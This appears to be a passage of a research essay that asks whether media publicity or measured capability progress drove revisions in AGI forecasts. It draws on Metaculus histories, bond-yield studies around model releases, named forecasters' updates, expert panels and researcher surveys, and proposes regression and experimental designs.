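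Researchers should choose events by a fixed rule, such as every AI result whose media coverage rises tenfold at least three months after publication. If they choose from memory, they will tend to pick episodes after which forecasts moved, which is the same selection problem as in the EntreMed case.

They could also create the publicity themselves, as Iyengar and Kinder did. Half of a panel, chosen at random, would read one article about a recent AI result, and the other half would read the same article plus five more that repeat it. Everyone would then update their AGI forecast. Both groups have the same information, so a difference between them is a direct estimate of the excess effect. With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is

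*2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations*

The 277 experts in LEAP's second wave would be enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and the 1,022 members of the public would be enough to detect a little under a fifth. A single survey could answer a question that might take decades to answer with the monthly regression. But reading five extra articles in one sitting is a poor substitute for seeing months of headlines, and panelists who know researchers are watching may be unusually careful.

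### Why share prices are an imperfect guide

The financial studies had far more data than there is for AGI forecasts, which all concern a single event. Five hundred companies reporting four times a year in 19 regions produce 38,000 combinations of event and region every year.

Trading also corrects share prices, and AGI forecasts have no equivalent correction. If excited readers push a share price too high, other investors can profit by selling, and the company's next results will show who was right. Nobody earns anything by correcting a Metaculus forecast that moved too far, and the question may stay unresolved for years. Someone who enters an early date during a week of headlines may calm down by the next week but never return to the site, so the early date stays in the data. If a crowd forecast doesn't reverse after publicity, that is therefore weak evidence that the publicity conveyed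 real information. A reversal within a week, like the one Tetlock found, would barely be visible on a crowd platform.

Share prices probably exaggerate how much publicity changes beliefs, because an investor who thought the EntreMed story was nonsense could still buy on Monday morning, hoping to sell to a more excited buyer that afternoon. Forecasters on Metaculus have no such reason to predict an AGI date they don't believe.

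Shorter-term AI questions could make up for some of these differences. A platform might have dozens of questions about benchmark scores, robots and revenue, each with its own media coverage, and most would resolve within a year or two. A researcher could compare a question that got publicity with similar ones that didn't, then check whether forecasters' revisions had made their forecasts more accurate. But forecasters may be more careful when their mistakes will soon show, so even if hype had little effect on these forecasts, it could still affect their AGI dates.

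## What moved crowd forecasts and market prices

Nobody appears to have published a joint regression of AGI forecasts on publicity and measured progress. In a 2026 review of the field, Sarma and colleagues wrote that it lacks, among other things, resolved forecasts and independent validation of influential models, and they recommended bringing in econometricians. Metaculus users have fitted trend lines to the site's history, and FutureSearch has charted when named forecasters changed their dates. The economists Andrews and Farboodi came closest to the regression in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They compared changes in the Metaculus forecast with changes in bond yields around the release of new AI models, but they did not measure publicity about AI.

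The swings in the Metaculus forecast offer a rougher test. The table covers four episodes for question 5121, the one on general AI.

| Episode | Metaculus median for AGI | Search interest | Other signs of publicity | Capability surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | About 2042 to 2036 | Missing | Light press coverage, intense discussion among specialists | Missing |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to March 2023 | 2036 in spring 2022, October 2031 in 2023, nothing dated in between | Missing | AI articles on 18 news sites rose from 132 to 842 a month | Missing |
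| 2025 | July 2031 to November 2033 | Missing | Tone turned sour, volume unknown | About zero for optimistic forecasters |
| 2026 | November 2033 to April 2030 | Missing | Enthusiasm returned from December 2025 | About one doubling of the time horizon by May |

Google Trends figures for these dates are public, but no study seems to have compared them with the forecasts. Google also changed its method in January 2022, just before the first episode. The first two capability surprises are missing because no published series of surprises goes back that far.

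### The fall before ChatGPT

In spring 2022, the median forecast moved about six years earlier, to 2036. People who followed the question attributed the change to recent technical papers, probably including those on DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, Google's language model PaLM, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. None of them drew nearly as much public attention as ChatGPT did later that year.

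A second Metaculus question, which asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, shows similar timing. Because it gives a probability for a fixed date, it avoids most of the drift that affects medians. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the probability fluctuated until early 2022, then climbed steeply and almost continuously from January to June. It climbed again after ChatGPT's release and was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023. A large part of the change in opinion therefore came before the public was paying much attention.

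However, specialists were paying a lot of attention. A forum commenter noticed at the time that about 60 new people had joined question 5121 within a few days, an increase of about 20%. The commenter suspected hype from alarmed posts about the papers on forums and popular blogs, but wasn't sure, and said the newcomers might have thought carefully about the evidence.

Sixty newcomers could easily have moved the median by themselves. A second commenter counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month earlier. Under Metaculus's weighting formula, the newest 60 of 354 predictions carry about 83% of the total weight. If the newcomers were the latest to predict, the published median mostly reflected their predictions, and the regulars might not have changed their minds. Any regulars who updated in the same days would reduce the newcomers' share of the weight.

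The influx of newcomers is a good explanation for a sudden drop, but not for a six-month rise on another question, because newcomers would have had to keep arriving there too. The episode is therefore evidence against newspapers as the cause, but not against excitement among specialists. Detecting that excitement would require a measure based on forecasters' own forums.

Even the start date of the fall is uncertain. One person who examined the chart placed the turning point in December 2021, before any of those papers, which would mean something else started the fall. Another saw a single steep revision in early 2022, but thought the data too noisy to identify the month.

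Sources disagree about the Metaculus median before 2022. Sarma and colleagues put it at about 2070 in 2020, but commenters who looked at the question in 2022 reported that it was 2032 in both August and November 2020 and had risen to 2047 by October 2021. If the commenters were right, the median moved fifteen years later even though research in 2021 kept showing that larger models worked better. One commenter wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. The question had fewer than 300 forecasters, so a few dozen joining or leaving could also have moved the median. Downloading the question's full history should show which dates are right.

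### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT's release is the closest example in the record of publicity without progress. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, running on GPT-3.5, part of a family of models that developers could already use. The free chat window was mainly what was new. GPT-4, a much more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. If forecasters respond to progress, they should have revised little in December and a lot in March. If they respond to publicity, much of the revision should have come in December and January.

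The probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose after ChatGPT's release, which fits the publicity account. But even a forecaster who knew all about GPT-3.5 could have learned from the launch that millions of people wanted the product, which made it likely that companies would spend more on AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. OpenAI had also finished the main training of GPT-4 by then, and rumours about it could have moved forecasts before its release.

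The median forecast on Metaculus question 5121 probably fell by between five and ten years from spring 2022 to 2023, and some of that drop came before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of October 2031 in 2023 and said that it had been mid-2057 a year earlier. A drop of about 25 years would be strong evidence that ChatGPT moved the forecast, but people writing at the time recorded dates between 2036 and 2042 for spring 2022.

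The median moved six years earlier, to 2036, in spring 2022, when press coverage was light. It then moved another four or five years earlier in a period with more than six times as much coverage. The larger first move seems to favor the technical papers as the explanation, but a closer date has less room to move. As a share of the expected wait for AGI, the first move was a fall of 30%, from about 20 years to 14. By the 2023 figure, the wait was between eight and nine years. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of AGI every year and saw no news would still have said 14, so the second fall was about 40%. Measured this way, the larger revision came in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

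The median for 1 March 2023 would be more informative than either comparison, because ChatGPT had been in the news for three months by then and GPT-4 was not released until two weeks later. Metaculus's history includes that median and the number of forecasters on each day.

### The lengthening of 2025

Over 2025, the crowd's median forecast for AGI moved 28 months later, from July 2031 to November 2033. Under a constant hazard, it would have moved 12 months later because a year had passed. The other 16 months took the median from 78 months away at the start of the year to 94 at the end, which implies that the crowd's hazard fell by about a sixth.

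The crowd's hazard wasn't constant, however. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026, 50% before April 2030 and 75% before April 2038. By late October, their median was June 2033, 38 months later. If a forecaster had kept February's distribution, with a steady hazard between each pair of quartiles, eight and a half months without AGI would have moved their median about 17 months later. With either method, a little under half of the lengthening can be explained without forecasters changing their minds.

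February's median was also 15 months earlier than the July 2031 median that 80,000 Hours gives for the start of the year. If both figures are right, the forecast moved 15 months earlier in a few weeks, while OpenAI's new reasoning models were in the news, and then moved 43 months in the other direction by the end of the year. A researcher who starts the episode in February would have to explain a much larger change than one who starts in January.

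Measured progress gave forecasters little reason to expect AGI later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, writes that the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown at two to three times its earlier rate since September 2024. 80,000 Hours also describes a check on predictions made by fairly optimistic people at the start of 2025. They were right on average about tests of AI ability, so their capability surprise was about zero. Their one big miss was on revenue, as they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year and the companies reached about $30 billion.

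Less optimistic forecasters presumably found the same test results better than expected, so their dates should have moved earlier. This makes the mood explanation attractive. Wiblin recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need a decade of work to function properly. Two months later, he compared them to a powerful alien tool.

The reply is that test scores didn't show how poorly the new skills carried over to messier work, or how expensive longer reasoning looked. In July 2026, Wiblin largely withdrew the argument about cost, citing Redwood Research's analysis of METR's tasks. As the tasks grew longer, using AI still cost about 3% as much as paying a person. Models were reasoning for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

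The argument about messy work has held up better. Andon Labs, which tests AI by putting it in charge of real businesses, let a model run a café in Stockholm. The model ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin still counts performance on such work as evidence for a later AGI date. But AI agents became useful for programming in late 2025 without visible progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, such as learning on the job.

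A forecaster who believed the cost argument in 2025 was mistaken, but not necessarily driven by hype. That depends on how strong the evidence looked at the time, and some of it looked weak. One influential estimate was that the new training method was a millionth as efficient as the old one, and 80,000 Hours later described the data behind it as thin. On such evidence, a careful forecaster could have moved their predicted date for AGI a few months later, but would have needed better reasons to move it by years.

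The easier Metaculus question, on weakly general AI, helps a little in choosing between the two explanations. Its median was December 2026 in December 2024, 24 months away, and May 2027 in July 2025, 22 months away. At the end of October it was again about 24 months away. Elapsed time explains the whole shift in the median date. If forecasters had become gloomier about AI in general and cut every hazard by a sixth, the wait should have grown from 24 months to 29.

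The crowd seems to have stayed confident that AI would soon pass the easier tests, but become somewhat less confident that it would go on to reach general ability. Weak generalisation would explain this, and it's harder to explain by mood alone. But the difference is only five months, and the two questions attract different forecasters.

Whether press coverage fell in 2025 or only became more negative also matters, because a simple article count would detect only a fall. Coverage probably became more negative without falling much. 80,000 Hours describes a popular media story that AI was useless and that the companies might soon go bankrupt, and spreading that story required writing about AI. Investment in AI also boomed that year, so at least one common measure of publicity rose while forecast AGI dates moved later. No published count of articles for 2025 settles whether coverage fell.

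### The reversal in 2026

The Metaculus median then moved three years earlier, reaching November 2030 by mid-2026. In early December Metaculus showed 15 April 2030, 43 months earlier than in January. Under a constant hazard, elapsed time pushes the date later, so forecasters had to revise by about 53 months to produce this movement. That is more than three times the 16 months left to explain in 2025.

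The AGI dates forecast in February 2025 and December 2026 are only eleven days apart, but the two forecasts are far from equal because the forecast wait fell from 62 months to 40. Between them, a date in October 2026 by which the crowd had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving passed without AGI.

The news in 2026 gave forecasters good reasons to revise, although a forecast that moves later one year and then earlier by a larger amount the next looks like a corrected overreaction. By May, the time horizon was about one doubling ahead of what the median expert on the LEAP panel had expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited ten qualitative predictions for the year five months early, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems. By then, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was already in doubt. The solution to the Navier–Stokes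 problem and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic came later in the year.

Surprises depend on what each forecaster expected, though. Wiblin had already expected the time horizon to double every four months, so he learned nothing when it did. He was surprised by how soon agents became useful and how quickly revenue grew. In July he estimated that all the evidence from 2026 had moved his AGI date about a year earlier, and he thought this was typical of people who follow AI closely. The Metaculus median moved about three times as far between January and mid-2026. The crowd may have overreacted, but newcomers could also have moved the median, and regulars may have started out more pessimistic than Wiblin.

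Publicity and progress rose together in this episode, so it is weaker evidence about the role of publicity than its size suggests. Wiblin describes a wave of hype that began when programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5 over the winter and was still growing in July. Programmers were excited because the tool worked. In a regression, 2026 would be one of the most influential periods and one of the hardest in which to separate the two predictors.

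Forecasts were also part of the publicity. In December, the most prominent factors on the Metaculus page included the AI Futures Project's November update. Another factor users added to the list was "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

### Treasury yields around model releases

Investors might provide better evidence than forecasters because they lose money when they are wrong. Andrews and Farboodi used the yields on US government bonds, meaning the annual returns buyers get at the current price. In economic theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AGI to make them much richer or to kill them. Either belief should reduce demand for bonds and push yields up.

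They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Because the releases came so close together, especially in 2025, they didn't simply average the yields around each one. They ran a regression in which each day's change in yield could depend on how many days it fell before or after every nearby release:

*daily change in yield = sum of the effects of all releases within 30 trading days + error*

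Adding up the daily effects gives the total change around a typical release. To check whether chance could explain this change, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with release dates drawn at random within each year.

Yields fell, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, which is large for this market, and yields were still lower about six weeks after the release. Falls this large were rare around random dates in the window of 15 trading days on either side, with a p-value of 0.039 after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. The result was weaker in the wider 30-day window, where the p-value was 0.132.

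Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the Metaculus median forecast for AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) in the narrower window. Yields fell mainly around the first group (p = 0.007) and did not change significantly around the second. Rank correlations between the Metaculus revisions and the yield changes were up to 0.61 in the narrower window, but weak and not significant in the wider one.

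A major release brings publicity almost by definition, so if publicity alone moved forecasts earlier, they should have moved earlier around nearly all 30 releases. They did so around 17, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often in 30 tosses about 29% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the hype account because, under a constant hazard, the passage of time alone moves the median about six weeks later over each window. Some releases also got bad press. Even so, the results fit poorly with the simplest version of that account, in which every launch leads forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

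However, the 17 releases can't be counted as good news about progress without further evidence. Andrews and Farboodi treat an earlier Metaculus date as a sign that a model showed faster progress than expected, which assumes what the joint regression would test. If Metaculus forecasters were reacting to excitement about a launch, the 17 releases were the most exciting ones, and the study's results would mean that bond investors reacted to the same excitement. The study controls for market volatility and the tone of economic news, but not for coverage of AI.

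Timing only partly separates the effect of AI progress from that of hype. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, so launch-day publicity can't have started the fall. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so news may have leaked, but rumours may have spread too. The fall lasted for weeks, whereas the effect of hype should fade. But six weeks may be too short to show a reversal, as three weeks were for EntreMed's shares.

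There are several competing explanations for the fall. In the simplest model, investors either expected lower economic growth after a release or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. To explain the average fall, expected annual growth would have to drop by 0.049 percentage points per release, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi call these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. Their September 2025 version used a smaller sample from 2023 and 2024 and put the drop in the chance of an extreme outcome at 0.208 points per release, more than twice as large.

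Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. AI could make shareholders richer but leave the people whose saving sets bond prices worse off. Wealthy people also save a larger share of their gains, so some of the profits from AI would go into bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this third explanation.

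None of these explanations shows why yields did not rise around the 13 releases after which AGI dates moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. On average, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because after that the probability was too close to 100% to move.

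Bond yields are therefore a very indirect measure of beliefs about AGI. A fall of a tenth of a point can't be converted into months on an AGI forecast, because economists disagree about whether expecting AGI sooner should raise or lower yields. Yields also respond to inflation, central banks and bank failures, and GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The result remains statistically significant when any single date is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are. Andrews and Farboodi cite a follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren, which found that yields fell around releases of models whose owners keep them private and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Both kinds of model can show that AI is advancing, so investors were probably reacting at least partly to who would profit.

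The study contains most of the data needed for a first joint regression, including 30 dated events and a Metaculus revision for each. A researcher would only have to add the press coverage of each release and the amount by which the model beat expectations. With 30 observations and one control, the regression could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.50 or higher, so publicity would have to explain at least about a quarter of the variation that capability leaves unexplained. The overlap between releases in 2025 would raise that threshold.

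## What moved expert panels and named forecasters

Crowd forecasts don't include the forecasters' reasons, and they can shift when new people join. Some well-known forecasters publish their arguments along with their dates, so a researcher can check whether the arguments justify the size of a revision. Panels follow the same people over time, but their organizers ask for an AGI date much less often.

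### The AI Futures Project in April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Most of the reasons the AI Futures Project gave for changing its forecasts were measurements. METR's revised time horizons showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. One reason, however, was how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three working years, and he lowered this to one.

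A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. The longest 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so with a constant doubling time the wait is

*old assumptions: log₂(6,000 / 1.5) × 5.5 ≈ 66 months*

*faster doubling: log₂(6,000 / 1.5) × 4 ≈ 48 months*

*faster doubling and lower requirement: log₂(2,000 / 1.5) × 4 ≈ 42 months*

Applying the measured trend first brings the date forward by 18 months, and the impression then brings it forward by another 6. If the impression is applied first, it accounts for about 9 months. Its share of the revision is therefore between a quarter and just over a third. The group's own model allows doublings to speed up, so its dates are earlier than these, and the split could differ too. Lifland's date moved by a similar number of months, and the reasons listed for him don't include a lower requirement.

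Other reasons were harder to classify as media attention or measured progress. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. This shows programmers found it useful, but excitement can also increase sales. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. Repeating a prediction adds no new facts, but the researchers might have withdrawn theirs if they had seen disappointing results inside their companies.

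Lifland and Kokotajlo also cited their own scoring of *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace the automated coder would arrive in 2028, earlier than either of their medians, so the estimate gave them no reason to move their dates later.

In August, the group said its forecasts had barely changed. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Kokotajlo's median at November 2027, about seven months earlier than in April, and Lifland's at January 2030, about five months earlier. Researchers should calculate revisions from the published dates, because a statement that forecasts "barely changed" could easily be recorded as no change.

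The August update added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the part of uplift above one doubles at a steady rate:

*months left = log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)] × doubling time*

Kokotajlo put the uplift needed at 20, current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The value for current uplift is largely a judgement, though as a number it can look like a measurement. A METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees had given an average of 4 in an internal survey. The formula gives 44 months if current uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

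Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster. Named forecasters influence each other, so their revisions aren't independent observations.

### METR's estimate and the November revisions

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" into 2027. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

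For the report that they gave as their main reason, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives

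*1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7*

which matches the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress could justify a large forecast revision. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If AI doubles overall progress without speeding up the growth of computing power, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of research work must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder once the easy ones are made, so Cotra guesses that research work has grown about ten times. If this argument is right, AI is much closer to replacing researchers than a twofold speed-up suggests.

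METR's estimate is probably the best-documented capability surprise in the record, because the forecasters had published their expectations less than three months earlier. It also concerned something they had already called important. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. A significant reason was that the new model predicted a smaller AI speed-up of research before that point. Evidence of a larger speed-up should therefore have moved their forecasts earlier, and it did. They had published that reason eleven months before November 2026, so they could not have invented it then to excuse a change of mood.

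The size of the surprise is less certain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A forecaster who preferred that figure had reason to revise their forecast much less. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of converting the news into a forecast date, and most gave medians between February 2027 and mid-2028.

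### One report as both information and publicity

METR published its report on 5 November, and the press covered it the same day, as in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts on 10 November. By 19 November the press was covering forecasters' revisions too, as in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), whose headline said that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A monthly regression would put the measurement, the coverage, the revisions and the coverage of the revisions in the same row.

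Some of the report's content wasn't new. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Its documentation for a Haiku model gave a figure of about 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to revise. If so, forecasters were partly reacting to old information that had become widely known.

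There is a more charitable explanation, which is that they hadn't trusted Anthropic's own figures. Suppose a forecaster gives a company's claims a quarter of their face value. After reading that progress is 1.7 times as fast, this forecaster believes in a speed-up of

*1 + 0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 1.18*

If METR then reports 1.9 and the forecaster believes it completely, the estimate rises by 0.72. Of that rise, 0.2 comes from the higher figure and 0.52 from trusting METR more than Anthropic. Trusting METR more is reasonable, but a measure of stale news would count the 0.52 as a reaction to repetition. The forecaster also has to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full report.

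Comparing forecasters helps a little, because they all saw the same coverage. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz, who already believed progress had accelerated, made only minor changes and still gave the superhuman AI researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards an earlier date for automated AI research. Davidson moved only moderately towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow research later.

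This pattern fits the evidence account. If excitement about the report had been the main cause, Mowshowitz should have moved as much as everyone else, and Davidson should have moved about equally on both questions. But Mowshowitz described those earlier beliefs only after the report came out. The forecasters also talk to each other. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before publication, and Lifland and colleagues used one of Davidson's models. These November revisions should therefore count as close to one observation in a regression.

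### Greenblatt's round trip

ryan_greenblatt, the forum name of Ryan Greenblatt, revised in the other direction in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5. Greenblatt's probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, and the probability for 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. Eight months had passed since the earlier forecasts. Under a constant hazard, that would account for at most about a third of the fall for 2029 and just over half of the fall for 2033.

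Progress in those months was faster than usual, but Greenblatt had thought an even faster pace plausible. His move to a later date would therefore look like a mistake in a regression on measured progress, but sensible in a regression on surprises. Coverage of GPT-5 was also gloomy, so either publicity or the surprise could explain the later date.

A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. But Greenblatt's argument used the whole year's trend. Greenblatt also acknowledged that a fast trend that had held through 2025 was more likely to continue until 2033, which counted against the revision. A forecaster looking for an excuse would have had little reason to mention this.

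In 2026, Greenblatt more than reversed the August revision. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability of just under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028, up from about 15%, and describes these guesses as unstable. The reversal is consistent with an earlier overreaction to GPT-5, but faster progress than expected could also justify it, even if the August revision was reasonable. Greenblatt had published a prediction that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years, and thought the roughly 96-day doubling time needed for very early automation was unlikely. METR's latest trend shows a doubling time of about 110 days, which is faster than Greenblatt predicted.

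### How to use stated reasons

A forecaster's stated reason for a revision may not have caused it, even if the reason is good. Every reason on the AI Futures Project's April list supported an earlier date. The news may have been unusually one-sided, or the forecasters may have looked for support after deciding which way to move their forecast.

Forecasters who publish a model make it possible to check. A researcher could put the new data into the old model, leave every judgement unchanged, and calculate

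*unexplained revision = actual revision − revision implied by the old model*

In the rough calculation for April, the doubling time would be part of the implied revision, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement would be part of the unexplained revision. If unexplained revisions consistently moved forecasts earlier after heavy positive coverage, that would be better evidence of hype than a correlation between coverage and the whole revision. Some of the unexplained revision would still be legitimate, because a person who uses a new model every day learns things that benchmarks don't measure.

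Forecasters could strengthen this test by saying in advance how they would respond to particular results. For example, Kokotajlo could have written in January how much he would change his forecast if the doubling time turned out to be four months. If his actual revision then differed, something other than the doubling time would have to explain the difference.

### LEAP's matched panel

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The averages were:

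| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts and superforecasters are the same people both times, so newcomers can't explain their changes.

The public's expectations changed least. Members of the public probably learn about AI mostly from general news, so if that coverage drove expectations, theirs should have changed at least as much as those of the other groups. Experts see technical evidence sooner. If evidence drove expectations, theirs should change when it surprises them, and they did change. Superforecasters' expectations changed most, perhaps because they started out expecting less and so found the same evidence more surprising. The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters might also have learned from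 the experts' forecasts, which the institute publishes.

The comparison is weak evidence against newspaper coverage as the main cause. Coverage turned negative in 2025 and enthusiastic again that winter, so a reader who believed all of it could have returned to their original view. Many members of the public may also ignore AI news, in which case neither publicity nor progress would affect them much. In addition, 15% of participants rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

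Expected impact is also a poor substitute for an AGI date. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, with the experts' median answers giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Yet superforecasters expect slightly less impact by 2040 than experts do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asks AI researchers almost the same questions in each survey, but most respondents are new. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of about 740 people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Korzekwa and co-authors report that the date for the automation of all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Over the same period, the sample grew almost fourfold, and it was drawn from six conferences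 and journals instead of two.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey by a different team and compares 49 people's answers with those they gave in 2016. Their combined median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though in such a small group the change could be chance. If the chance of AGI arriving stayed the same each year until it arrived, elapsed time would account for about three of the 14 years.

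Separate samples of researchers showed a much smaller change, from 2058 to 2060. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team had changed the definition. New respondents gave a date for machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while re-contacted respondents still answered about every task. The new target was easier and should have produced an earlier date, so the two-year change may understate the move towards later dates.

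Forecasts for particular abilities moved the other way, toward earlier dates. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. General excitement about AI should have moved both kinds of forecast earlier.

Researchers can also miss news altogether. Alexander notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten a former champion in 2019. Both the press and technical papers had reported that result, so these respondents seem to have followed neither publicity nor progress very closely. But the survey included several milestones AI had already reached, and some respondents may have assumed the questions meant something harder.

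The main obstacle to using these surveys is the time between them. AI Impacts calls the gap between the 2022 and 2023 rounds "an eventful fourteen months". ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the boom in coverage all fell within it. Suppose, in invented units, that publicity rose by four and capability beat expectations by two. Ignoring the drift from elapsed time, the 13-year change gives

*4b + 2c = 13*

This is true if *b* is 3.25 and *c* is zero, if *b* is zero and *c* is 6.5, and for every combination in between. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure the 13 more precisely but would not show which combination is correct.

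AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. There have now been four rounds, which give three changes between rounds. The regression has three coefficients, *a*, *b* and *c*, so it would normally fit three changes perfectly, whatever had caused them. The answers must be dated to December 2024 rather than 2026, because the respondents hadn't seen any of 2025's models.

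News that arrives during a survey would allow a better test. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview three days before LEAP's eighth wave closed. Comparing AGI forecasts made before and after that result would isolate a few days of news instead of fourteen months. People who answer at the last minute may differ from the rest, and three days may bring too few answers, but the institute could design later waves to allow this comparison.

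### Most forecasters expected too little

Most of the predictions Todd scored in October 2026 had been too low. Todd's own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But developments that company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

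Forecasters erred in both directions. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high, and *AI 2027* described faster progress than has occurred. The scores weaken the charge of over-optimism, but forecasters could still be too optimistic about AGI dates, particularly if AI keeps improving faster at tests than at messy work.

We can't tell from the scores why forecasts moved, because forecasts can follow the headlines even when their dates are too late, as Ruth's did. Repeated underestimates of progress might even suggest that forecasters respond too little to technical evidence, since a careful forecaster shouldn't keep being surprised in the same direction.

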